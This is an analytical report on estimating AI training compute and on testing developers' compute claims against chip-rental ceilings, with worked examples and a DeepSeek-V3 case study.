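Developers can avoid much of the waiting by letting training continue while other chips generate new answers. Reflection AI did this for Beam, using 3.9 to 5.4 chips to generate answers for every chip that updated the model. It doesn't give an MFU for this phase, which occupied about 10,500 chips for four weeks, or about 7.1 million accelerator-hours, compared with 3.2 million for pre-training.

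The effect on the used fraction can be large. If Beam's reinforcement learning achieved 5% of peak, its 7.1 million hours would have produced 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than pre-training produced in under half as many hours. For both phases together, C would be about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP and K about 8.3 × 10^25, so the used fraction would drop from 13% to about 7%. A developer that moves compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning would therefore lower its used fraction even if it reported every operation.

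### The reports about xAI

Some of the lowest figures come from the press. According to The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*, xAI had around 500,000 Nvidia chips in 2026 but an MFU of about 11% in the preceding weeks. The source was one person who had seen an internal memo. Business Insider had already reported on the same memo, so the two reports are not independent. A researcher at a rival company told The Information that 11% was appallingly low, though most of xAI's competitors find it hard to get past 40%.

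News sites soon compared xAI with its competitors. Mujtaba, in *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, puts Meta and Google at 43–46% across their fleets. However, 43% is the highest figure Meta reported for Llama 3, and 46% is the figure Google reported for PaLM. If Mujtaba's range comes from those papers, the article compares the best published results for single training runs from 2022 and 2024 with a company-wide average from 2026.

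A company's average includes idle chips, small experiments and pauses while researchers study their results. The Information describes training as "bursty" for this reason. Beam's 13% is the closer comparison for xAI because it includes lost time, and next to it 11% is low but not extraordinary. If the 11% covers all of xAI's chips, no single training run can have used more than 11% of the ceiling for those weeks, because that was the total for all the company's counted work.

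### Failures, restarts and spare chips

In a large run, every chip depends on the others, so one broken part can stop thousands of them. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between chips, cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 chips. If each chip's network link failed once in five years on average, the first failure would come within half an hour (43,800 hours divided by 100,000 links is about 26 minutes). Faults that slow a component without stopping it are harder to notice. The paper also cites evidence that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average.

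Beam's pre-training recovered from 103 interruptions. The median time until training resumed was 9.7 minutes, but the chips then took another 34 minutes to return to 90% of normal speed. Reflection AI estimates that the run lost about an hour in all to a typical restart. In 19 cases, another crash came before the cluster had returned to full speed. The company also used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of the 21.9 days. It had fixed many of the problems by the last fifth of the run, when the share of productive time rose from 73.2% to 92.3%.

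Other runs have lost much less. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 55 days of pre-training on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s. Failures interrupted training 23 times and took 22.6 hours in total, less than 2% of the period. The operators trained on 60 of their 63 computers and kept three as spares, so the spares accounted for almost 5% of the chip-hours, more than the failures did.

Reflection AI also kept spares, assigning 64 of the 72 chips in each rack to the main job and leaving the other eight for less urgent work. If its invoice covered whole racks, the accelerator-hours would be 12.5% higher than for the 6,144 chips alone, and pre-training would have used between 11% and 12% of the ceiling.

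The share of time lost varies even within one company. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports that six recommendation models lost between 15% and 41% of their total time before the engineers improved their system. Recovery after failures was the largest cause for every model. These models choose what to show users, and training them is a different kind of work from training language models.

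### Reserved chips with nothing to do

Some chips in a cluster have no job to run. *GFS* (2025) reports that in October 2024, jobs occupied less than 80% of the available time on each of the three most powerful types of chip in a working cluster of 10,365 chips. One reason was fragmentation, in which free chips are scattered in groups too small for the next large job.

Chips can also be idle while people wait for them. *DeepShare* (2026) monitored a university cluster of 219 chips for a week and found an average compute utilization of 19.8%. Each group had a fixed monthly quota and used it up in bursts during the day. Its jobs then had to wait even though chips were free. The paper cites production studies that found utilization between 25% and 52%.

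A job that holds a chip may not be using it either. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) found that half of the jobs on a research cluster kept the chip's processing cores less than 5% busy on average. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) examined the same problem at an academic cluster, but cautions that its overall figures don't represent industry. In a survey for VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 81% of companies running AI in production said their chips were idle at least half the time. These were the companies' own estimates, and few of the companies are likely to train large models.

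*SAKURAONE* (2026) describes the cluster that most resembles a rental by an AI developer, a system that a single organization used to develop language models. Failed jobs made up 16.9% of all jobs but only 0.3% of the occupied chip time, because most of them failed early or were small. Jobs cancelled by users took the largest share of the time. Some of that time may have been wasted, but researchers also cancel jobs once they have learned what they wanted. Most jobs were small, while a few large ones used most of the chip-hours. The paper compares this with earlier findings, including Jeon and colleagues' 2019 study of a Microsoft cluster.

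Most of these studies measure how much of the time a chip's processing cores are active. These percentages can't replace MFU in the identity, because a chip that is always active may still achieve only 20% of its peak. They are more useful as evidence about the run share, *a*, because they show how many of the paid hours did little or no work. Figures from academic clusters probably overstate those hours for a company that rents thousands of chips for a planned run.

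### Other projects

Idle time may matter less than the other work a developer does on the same chips. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, estimated how much of three companies' research compute went to the runs that produced released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

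| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on research compute | About $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Models included | Released models such as GPT-4.5 | Released in 2025 | Released October 2024 to September 2025 |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched the spending to models released one quarter later, because companies pay for compute some months before they release a model. The figure for OpenAI comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

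For the Chinese companies, the researchers started from Epoch AI's estimates of the FLOP used to train each model. They converted these to chip-hours using an assumed utilization, which was an MFU of 15% to 35% for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). They then converted the chip-hours to dollars using an assumed rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values, each time using the same utilization and price for every model.

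The researchers assume inconsistent utilization ranges for reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The midpoints on their logarithmic scale are 10% and about 3%, so the same amount of reinforcement learning would cost about three times as much under the appendix's range.

A smaller problem is that the two peak figures match different versions of the H100. The 16-bit figure of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s matches the SXM version, but the 8-bit figure of 1.513 × 10^15 FLOP/s matches the slower PCIe card. This affects only MiniMax-M2, whose estimated cost is about 30% too high if MiniMax used the SXM version.

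The result for MiniMax depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost $18 million to train, with a 90% range from $5 million to $51 million, and say this is about 40% of the company's spending on final runs. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops from 22.6% to 12.2%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes research on Hailuo. The spending total is also uncertain. Epoch AI lists $142 million of research compute for MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than the $141 million that Denain and Wu use for a full year. If the nine-month figure is right, the 22.6% share is too high.

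The researchers stress that they measured spending, not the operations performed. Experiments usually achieve lower utilization than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. Spending is still the more useful measure for comparison with rental records, because providers charge for chip-hours, and at a constant price the share of spending equals the share of chip-hours.

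Several differences remain between the study's shares and the run share for a single model:

- Each share combines all the models that a company released in the period, while a developer's compute claim concerns one of them.
- The totals leave out the chips that serve finished models to users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that these took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and a smaller part in 2024. At Z.ai they took only about 5% of the compute spending in the first half of 2025, according to Epoch AI's other data.
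- The European rule excludes exploratory research but includes private synthetic data, which Denain and Wu treat as part of the research before the final run. The compute that counts for a model can therefore be higher than their figure for the final run.
- Z.ai also owns some hardware, and its disclosed spending covers only what it paid to other companies. MiniMax uses only cloud services, so its figures come closest to a complete set of rental records.

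### Combining the causes

The used fraction is the run share multiplied by utilization, so it might seem reasonable to multiply MiniMax's 22.6% by each end of the 15–35% range. That would be a mistake, because the 22.6% already depends on the assumed utilization. Let S be the total spending, q the price of a chip-hour and p the chip's peak. The share of spending that went to final runs is

share = C × q ÷ (3,600 × p × u × S)

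and the ceiling on everything the company rented is

K = 3,600 × p × S ÷ q

Multiplying the share by u gives C × q ÷ (3,600 × p × S), which is C/K and doesn't depend on utilization. If the chips ran more efficiently than the researchers assumed, the final runs needed fewer hours, and the smaller share exactly offsets the higher utilization. The table shows this for MiniMax, treating all the compute as pre-training. The middle row uses 23%, the midpoint of the researchers' range on a logarithmic scale.

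| Assumed utilization | Share of spending on final runs | Used fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 34.5% | 5.2% |
| 23% | 22.6% | 5.2% |
| 35% | 14.8% | 5.2% |

The same calculation for Z.ai gives 2.8%. These companies' final runs therefore used roughly 5% and 3% of what their rented chips could have computed at peak. OpenAI's share comes from a separate estimate, so the same calculation doesn't directly apply to it.

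The fraction of the ceiling used depends on the assumed rental price, because at a lower price the same spending buys more hours and the ceiling rises. The midpoint of the researchers' price range is about $2.12 per chip-hour. At $1.50, the fractions would be 3.7% for MiniMax and 2.0% for Z.ai, and at $3.00 they would be 7.3% and 4.0%. An invoice would remove this uncertainty because it lists the hours.

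Reinforcement learning would lower the estimates. If half of MiniMax's spending on final runs went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilization, average utilization would be about 16% instead of 23%, and the used fraction would be 3.7%. If reinforcement learning ran at 3% utilization, the appendix's midpoint, the used fraction would be about 3%. These calculations use a 16-bit ceiling for nearly all the work. Against a safe 8-bit ceiling, the original estimates, before any adjustment for reinforcement learning, would fall to about 2.6% for MiniMax and 1.4% for Z.ai.

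The compute reported for a single model would be an even smaller fraction of the ceiling if the regulator calculated the ceiling from a full year of the company's invoices. If Hailuo 02 accounts for 40% of MiniMax's spending on final runs, its training used only about 2% of the 16-bit ceiling. The fraction is much higher when the records cover only the chips and dates of the run. For Beam's pre-training, it was 13%.

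## What does a gap between the claim and the ceiling show?

Honest developers routinely use only 3% to 5% of what their rented chips could have computed, so a claim far below the ceiling is normal. Suppose a developer reports 7 × 10^24 FLOP for a model, and its provider's invoices list 250 million H100-hours, or about 28,500 chips for a year. At the chips' peak 16-bit speed, the ceiling is 8.9 × 10^26 FLOP, so the claim is less than 1% of it. The invoices are consistent with the claim, even though the gap looks suspicious. They are equally consistent with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and with the chips never having been used.

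Complete records establish that

0 ≤ C ≤ K

and nothing narrower. With the Commission's 30% margin, this developer has underreported only if C is more than 1.3 × R, or 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP. To prove that, an analyst has to rule out every value of C up to 9.1 × 10^24, and the ceiling only rules out values above 8.9 × 10^26. Some other evidence has to supply a minimum, m, so that C lies between m and K. The claim then contradicts the evidence if m is greater than 1.3 × R.

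A bigger gap doesn't change this. If the developer had rented twice as many hours, C could have been twice as high, but it could still have been 7 × 10^24.

Multiplying the ceiling by a typical used fraction gives an estimate of what a typical developer would have done with the same chips, not a minimum. At 4%, the rental would have produced 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the claim. But if 4% is the median, half of all honest developers use a smaller fraction.

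### How a rental can shift the odds

A gap can still be evidence without being proof. The usual way to measure the strength of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is under two explanations:

likelihood ratio = probability of this rental if the claim is true ÷ probability of this rental if the claim is false

An analyst estimates the odds that the claim is true before seeing the rental records, then multiplies those odds by the ratio. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, and a ratio below 1 supports underreporting.

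The ratio is exactly 1 if the developer would have rented the same capacity either way. A company might sign a one-year contract for 30,000 chips before deciding how large its next model will be. It pays for the same hours whether training takes 7 × 10^24 FLOP or 2 × 10^25, so the invoice doesn't show which happened. The gap is evidence only to the extent that the developer would have rented more for a larger training run.

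### An invented example

The developer and probabilities in this example are invented. The developer reports 7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the only alternative is that it used 2 × 10^25. Its rental depends on the size of the run. The used fraction follows a log-normal distribution, so its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median is 4% and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 0.8, which puts the used fraction between about 1% and 15% for nine developers in ten. The same distribution applies whether or not the developer tells the truth.

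The table works through two possible rentals, using the 16-bit peak. The distances from the median are in standard deviations.

| | 50 million H100-hours | 250 million H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 8.9 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Used fraction if the claim is true | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| Distance from the median | 0.02 below | 2.0 below |
| Used fraction if the run took 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 11.2% | 2.2% |
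| Distance from the median | 1.3 above | 0.7 below |
| The rental favours | the claim, by 2.3 to 1 | underreporting, by 6.1 to 1 |

The last row comes from the height of the bell curve, which at z standard deviations from the centre is proportional to e^(−z²/2). For the smaller rental, the height is almost 1 if the claim is true and 0.43 if it is false, a ratio of about 2.3. For the larger rental, the heights are 0.13 and 0.77.

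The smaller rental makes the claim more credible, even though its ceiling is 25 times the claimed compute. This is because a developer that needed 2 × 10^25 FLOP would usually have rented more than 50 million hours.

The larger rental counts against the developer, though less than a ratio of 6 to 1 might suggest. If the analyst initially put the chance of underreporting at 5%, the odds were 1 to 19. Multiplying them by the ratio, 6.1, gives odds of 6.1 to 19, a probability of about 24%. An analyst who accused every developer in this position would be wrong in about three out of four cases.

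Under these assumptions, the result for any size of rental follows from one formula:

odds in favour of underreporting = (K ÷ K₀)^b

K₀ is the ceiling at which the rental supports neither figure over the other. It equals √(R × A) ÷ f, where A is the alternative figure and f is the median used fraction. The exponent b is ln(A ÷ R) ÷ s², where s is the standard deviation of the logarithm. Here K₀ is about 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP, or 83 million H100-hours, and b is 1.64. To raise a 5% suspicion to 50%, the rental has to favour the alternative by 19 to 1. That takes about 500 million H100-hours, or 57,000 H100s running for a year, for a model that supposedly needed 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

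### How the assumptions change the result

The spread of the used fraction has a large effect because the formula squares it. In the next table, the median stays at 4% and only the spread changes.

| Standard deviation of the logarithm | Range containing 90% of developers | 50 million hours | 250 million hours | Chance of underreporting after 250 million hours, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
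| 0.44 | 1.9% to 8.2% | 16 to 1 for the claim | 390 to 1 for underreporting | 95% |
| 0.8 | 1.1% to 15% | 2.3 to 1 for the claim | 6.1 to 1 for underreporting | 24% |
| 1.2 | 0.6% to 29% | 1.4 to 1 for the claim | 2.2 to 1 for underreporting | 11% |

A wider spread weakens the evidence in both directions, since very low and very high used fractions are then less surprising. The first row of the table is included as a warning against calculating the spread from too few companies. Its value of 0.44 is the standard deviation for MiniMax and Z.ai, the only two companies with usable figures. Two companies are far too few to measure a spread, and an analyst who relied on this figure would treat a 5% suspicion as near certainty.

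Even the figure for a single company is uncertain. For MiniMax without its video models, Denain and Wu give a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5% for the share of spending that went to final runs. The shape of the distribution is also an assumption. The result for 250 million hours depends on how often honest developers use less than 1% of their ceiling, and the published figures cover too few developers to estimate that frequency.

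The 4% median comes from 16-bit ceilings. Combining it with the safe 8-bit ceiling would double K and make the same 250 million hours appear to favour underreporting by 19 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. If more reinforcement learning lowered the median to 2%, the 250 million hours would favour underreporting by only 2 to 1.

The strength of the evidence depends on which alternative to the reported compute the analyst considers. A regulator may worry most about a developer that used just over 10^25 FLOP and reported a little less. If the alternative is 10^25 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^25, the 250 million hours favour underreporting by 2.2 to 1, so the evidence is weaker in the case where a small lie would help the developer most. Alternatives above 2 × 10^25 FLOP add little. With the original median and spread, the ratio cannot exceed about 8 to 1, which would raise the 5% suspicion to 29%.

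The example also assumes that the developer chose its rental to suit the run. Suppose there is an even chance that other plans determined the size of the rental, and that those plans would have produced 250 million hours about as often as a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would. The evidence then favours underreporting by about 1.7 to 1, down from 6.1 to 1, and the probability of underreporting ends up at 8%.

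The starting figure of 5% is invented as well. Heim and colleagues warn that self-reporting by AI companies may be unreliable because the incentives to obscure results are growing. Their warning justifies some suspicion, but not a particular starting figure. Finding the larger rental would raise the probability of underreporting from 1% to about 6%, or from 20% to about 60%.

### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published enough to try these calculations on a real model. In 2025, Erben and colleagues wrote that no other developer of reasoning models had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. DeepSeek (2024), in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, says that training the language model V3 took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800s. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any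 one token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula based on the model's size gives

C ≈ 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Calculating the ceiling requires the H800's peak throughput. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) say in *DeepSeek Debates*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that the H800 has the same computational power as the H100 but slower connections between chips. The H800 comes in SXM and PCIe versions. The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* presumes that DeepSeek used the SXM version, and DeepSeek's description of how it linked the chips within each computer also suggests this. The table includes both versions and uses their dense peaks.

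| Version and number format | Ceiling (FLOP) | Estimated compute as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| SXM, 16-bit | 9.9 × 10^24 | 33% |
| SXM, 8-bit | 2.0 × 10^25 | 17% |
| PCIe, 16-bit | 7.6 × 10^24 | 43% |
| PCIe, 8-bit | 1.5 × 10^25 | 22% |

For either version of the chip, the 16-bit ceiling is below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the 8-bit ceiling is above it. If DeepSeek had trained V3 entirely in 16-bit, the hours alone would show that the model was below the threshold. However, DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for most of the large multiplications and longer formats for the rest. The limit for this mixture is between the two ceilings, and with SXM chips it exceeds 10^25 FLOP if as little as 2% of the operations were in 8-bit.

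The hours therefore don't prove that V3 is below the threshold, although it almost certainly is. To reach 10^25 FLOP, the SXM chips would have had to average half their 8-bit peak across all the hours DeepSeek counted, three times the level in the table. DeepSeek would also have had to train on about 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as it reported.

V3's shares are much higher than 3% to 5% because the 2.788 million hours cover only V3's training. DeepSeek explicitly excluded earlier research and experiments. The run share is therefore close to 1, and the percentages mostly measure utilization.

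### Checking DeepSeek's figures

The hours come from DeepSeek, not from a provider's records. The report describes the cluster as the company's own, and Patel and colleagues believe that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. Outsiders have therefore had to check DeepSeek's numbers mainly against its other numbers.

A later paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), puts training compute at about 250 billion operations per token. Multiplying by 14.8 trillion tokens gives 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 13% more than the simple formula gives. The difference probably comes from attention, which the simple formula leaves out. Zhao and colleagues also work for DeepSeek, so the paper shows that the company's documents agree, but it is not an outside check.

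*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) makes a more independent estimate, replacing DeepSeek's token count with a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives 13.4 trillion tokens. From this it estimates 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. The agreement may be partly luck, because the rule of thumb comes from models that use all their parameters for every token, while V3 uses about one in eighteen.

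Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* is the most direct reply to the suspicion of underreporting. It calculates that V3's pre-training achieved about 23% of the chips' peak, assuming the PCIe version and 8-bit arithmetic, or about 17% with the faster SXM version. If DeepSeek had reported far too few hours for the work, utilization would have been implausibly high. Neither figure is unusually high, so Epoch AI finds it more puzzling that the run took so many hours.

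The explanation for the gap is the traffic between experts. DeepSeek spread the experts over many chips, and each token had to reach eight of them in each of 58 layers. This moved about 10^20 bytes over the whole run. If all the data had gone over the slower network between computers, this step alone would have taken more than 11 days, and training involves several steps like it. DeepSeek reduced the delay by computing while data was in transit and by keeping more of the traffic within each computer.

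This shows that the hours, the tokens and the size of the model are consistent with one another, but a careful liar could make false figures consistent too. If DeepSeek had really trained V3 on 29.6 trillion tokens over 5.3 million hours of pre-training and halved both numbers in its report, Epoch AI's calculation would still have given 23%. In a footnote to *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts the reported cost at face value but notes that outsiders can verify the size of the model and not the number of tokens. Independent records of the hours would make this kind of lie much harder, because DeepSeek couldn't have halved them.

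### The dispute over DeepSeek's costs

Few people outside the industry paid attention to V3 until January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on it. DeepSeek had priced V3's GPU hours at $2 each, a total of about $5.6 million. Many people compared this with the billions that American companies were spending on AI, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Others suspected that DeepSeek had misstated its costs.

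One reason was the model's quality. Epoch AI notes that Llama 3 70B, a Meta model, used about twice as much compute as V3 but did much worse on tests. It attributes the difference to V3's better methods, and V3's published design supports that explanation. Amodei reached a similar conclusion from cost trends. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year, so a model somewhat worse than the leading American models from a year earlier could cost about eight times less. On that view, the reported cost could be explained without a hidden cluster.

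Critics also pointed to the number of chips DeepSeek seemed to have. Patel and colleagues believed it had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s, about 10,000 H100s, and some H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell in China. They put the total cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and said the $6 million headline figure was wrong as a measure of the model's cost. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* cites estimates that DeepSeek's chips were equivalent to 20,000 to 50,000 A100s, the generation before Hopper.

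The figures here are an estimate and a company's claim, not records. If the estimate of 50,000 chips is right, DeepSeek's whole fleet could have supplied the chip-hours for V3 in less than two and a half days. DeepSeek says it used 2,048 chips, which would have taken about eight weeks. The gap is large, but much of it comes from comparing the whole fleet with the chips used for one model.

The $1.6 billion pays for equipment that lasts for years, while the $5.6 million is a notional rent for a single run. Patel and colleagues say that DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and that the two used them for trading, research and serving models to users as well as for training. Critics mainly objected to what the $6 million covered, but DeepSeek had already said that it left out research and experiments. Interconnects added a correction to its article to acknowledge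 this.

In *Written Testimony* to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, Gregory Allen made the same objection to comparing $5 million with American companies' spending. He said the figure left out hundreds of experiments and the fine-tuning after pre-training. He is right about the experiments, but according to The Next Platform, DeepSeek's total includes 5,000 hours for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as 119,000 hours for teaching the model to handle longer texts.

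V3's experiments seem to explain only a small part of the gap. Interconnects guesses that they took two to four times the compute reported for the model. If that ratio also holds for GPU-hours, V3 and its experiments took between 8 and 14 million. The 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s alone would have provided 175 million GPU-hours in a year, so V3 and its experiments would account for less than a tenth of that. The rest could have gone to other models, to users or to High-Flyer's trading, or the GPUs could have sat idle. Outside estimates of the fleet can't show how DeepSeek used it.

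According to Interconnects, DeepSeek used an early version of its reasoning model to write training data for V3. If those data were private, the compute used to generate them, which the claim omits, counts towards V3's total under the European rule. Generating them would have had to take about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, twice as much as training V3 itself, to bring the total over 10^25.

### What the size of the fleet adds

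The fleet is weak evidence of V3's true compute because DeepSeek and High-Flyer probably had many of the chips long before they trained the model. The United States banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023, and Amodei thinks DeepSeek's H800s were probably shipped before then. He dates V3's training to the end of 2024. The two companies would have owned those H800s whether V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP or three times as much, so the likelihood ratio for that part of the fleet is close to 1.

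The result depends heavily on the period the analyst counts. Over the eight weeks in which DeepSeek says it trained V3, the 20,000 H800s and H100s have a 16-bit ceiling of about 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP. V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is 3.4% of that, in line with other developers. Under the invented example's distribution, which has a median of 4%, the fleet favours DeepSeek's figure over a true total of 10^25 FLOP by about 2 to 1. If the analyst counts the same chips for a full year instead, V3's share drops to 0.5%, and the same calculation favours underreporting by about 13 to 1.

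The second result would be meaningless even if the chips' arrival dates weren't a problem. The 4% median covers all the models a company released over about a year, and V3 was only one of DeepSeek's models. A fair comparison would need the compute for all of them and would have to exclude the hours used by High-Flyer and by DeepSeek's users.

### The later figure for R1

Patel and colleagues also argued that the original R1 paper omitted its compute because the number would have revealed more chips than DeepSeek wanted to admit. Later in 2025, according to Jacobs's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*, DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature* reporting that training had cost $294,000 and used 512 H800s.

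Turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000, less than the roughly $1 million that Epoch AI had estimated. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek used for V3, $294,000 buys 147,000 chip-hours, which could deliver at most about 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP in 16-bit or 1.05 × 10^24 in 8-bit. Epoch AI had estimated 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP for the first phase of reinforcement learning alone.

Epoch AI's estimate exceeds the first ceiling and is 58% of the second, a much larger share than reinforcement learning normally achieves. Either the estimate was too high or the published cost is incomplete. An overestimate is more likely, because Epoch AI had to guess how many answers the model generated at each step and warned that this was the largest uncertainty in its calculation.

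ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* says that DeepSeek appears vindicated because R1 has been through peer review. Reviewers can ask whether a paper's numbers are consistent, but they don't normally inspect a company's hardware logs, and the chip count and cost still come from DeepSeek.

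## What would set a minimum on the compute a run must have used?

The invented developer reported 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller of its two possible rentals, 50 million H100-hours, could have supplied at most 1.78 × 10^26 FLOP. To contradict the developer's claim, allowing for the Commission's 30% margin, an analyst would have to show that the run used more than 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

Showing that the chips were busy doesn't set a minimum on the run's compute. If they averaged at least 20% of their peak over all the billed hours, they performed at least 3.56 × 10^25 operations, five times the reported compute. But the reported run could have used all of those operations or none of them, because the developer may have used the chips to train another model, run experiments or answer users' queries.

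### The lower bound

The analyst also needs a limit on the other work. Let f be the lowest average utilization that the evidence allows over all billed hours, including idle ones. Let O be the most compute that everything except the reported run can have used. The chips performed at least f × K operations, and at most O of them belonged to other work, so the run must account for the rest:

C ≥ f × K − O

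The table applies this to the invented developer, assuming that its other work used at most 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The amounts are in units of 10^25 FLOP.

| Minimum average utilization | Minimum for all work | Minimum for the run | Does it contradict the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.96 | 0 | No |
| 15% | 2.67 | 0.67 | No |
| 20% | 3.56 | 1.56 | Yes |
| 35% | 6.23 | 4.23 | Yes |

With a 20% floor, the run used at least 1.56 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice what the developer reported. With a 15% floor, the minimum is 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than the reported figure. The minimum equals the reported figure at a floor of about 16.3%.

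This argument doesn't depend on what other developers do. The same rental made the claim more credible, by 2.3 to 1, when judged by the share of rented compute that developers typically use. But proof of a 20% minimum and of a limit on other work would still show that the claim is false.

Small errors matter because the minimum is the difference between two larger numbers. Each percentage point of utilization changes the minimum by 1.78 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the reported compute. If the true total were 10% lower than the analyst estimated and the other work could be 10% higher, the minimum would fall from 1.56 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which would barely contradict the claim.

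An analyst with evidence for specific periods can often get a higher minimum by calculating each period separately. Suppose the chips averaged at least 30% utilization in the first half of the rental and 10% in the second, while other work used at most 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the first half and 1.5 × 10^25 in the second. The run then used at least 2.17 × 10^25 FLOP in the first half. In the second half, other work could account for all the compute the chips are known to have performed, so the minimum is zero. The minimum for the whole run is therefore 2.17 × 10^25 FLOP, whereas a single calculation over the whole rental would give only 1.56 × 10^25.

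A safe ceiling assumes the chip's fastest number format and includes any doubtful hours. A minimum requires the opposite choices, because overstating K would make it too high. The analyst should therefore leave out doubtful hours and assume the slowest format in which the chips may have worked. Missing invoices can make a ceiling false but don't invalidate a minimum, since any part of the run done at a second provider only adds to C.

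### Deducting recomputation

Chip counters include the operations used to recompute activations, but the European rule leaves them out. If a run recomputes all its activations, the analyst has to divide the measured operations by 4/3.

How much this changes the minimum depends on how the analyst measured the other work. If the limit of 2 × 10^25 also comes from chip counters, the run performed at least 1.56 × 10^25 operations. At least 1.17 × 10^25 of those count, so the claim is still false.

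If the limit on the other work comes from the developer's own totals, it probably excludes recomputation. The other work could then have used up to 2.67 × 10^25 operations on the chips, leaving 8.9 × 10^24 for the run. Only 6.7 × 10^24 of those would count once recomputation is excluded, so there would be no contradiction.

The allowance may need to be larger than a third. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of an operator that declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The numbers are illustrative, but an analyst who doesn't know how the developer trained its model would have to allow for a similar gap.

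### The cost of idle chips

The simplest argument for a minimum is that nobody pays for chips and leaves them idle. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek used to price its own training, the invented developer's rental cost $100 million, so it presumably planned to use the chips.

However, the rent shows what the developer expected the chips to be worth, not how many operations they performed. Once the developer has signed a fixed-term contract, leaving a chip idle costs nothing extra. It may keep some chips idle as spares in case others fail, or so that the next run can start at once. Reinforcement learning can also be worth the rent even though it has low utilization.

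Published figures also show low average utilization on some large, expensive clusters. Beam's pre-training averaged 13.9% of peak, including lost time. If we assumed utilization of at least 13.9%, the hypothetical developer's minimum would be 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than it reported. At the 11% that the press reported for xAI, the minimum would be zero. The cost of the rental makes it unlikely that the cluster sat almost entirely idle, but it can't establish that average utilization was above 16.3%.

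### Other developers' figures

Another problem with figures from similar hardware is that they come from someone else's run. According to Baker and colleagues, a chip's utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software. A 1% floor is of no use to the analyst, who would need a reason to think this developer's utilization couldn't have fallen below any higher floor.

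Matching the hardware more closely narrows the range but does not establish a minimum. If ten developers trained similar models on H100s and all achieved at least 20%, an eleventh might still have fallen below that because of worse software or more failures. Developers also choose which results to publish and have little reason to include bad ones. Most published figures cover a single training run, while f has to cover the whole rental.

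### A regulator's default value

A regulator could avoid the question by choosing a figure itself. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes audits of how much compute cloud companies provide to each customer. The audits are meant for possible future export rules, under which the United States might let foreign cloud companies buy American chips only if they limit how much compute they sell.

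The cloud company would collect its allocation logs, billing records and any measurements of utilization or power. It would estimate each customer's compute with the formula from the Commission's hardware method. If it couldn't measure utilization, it could apply a default value to the billed accelerator-hours or infer the compute from power readings. It would then add up each customer's jobs, compare the sum with the total hours billed and report the results twice a year.

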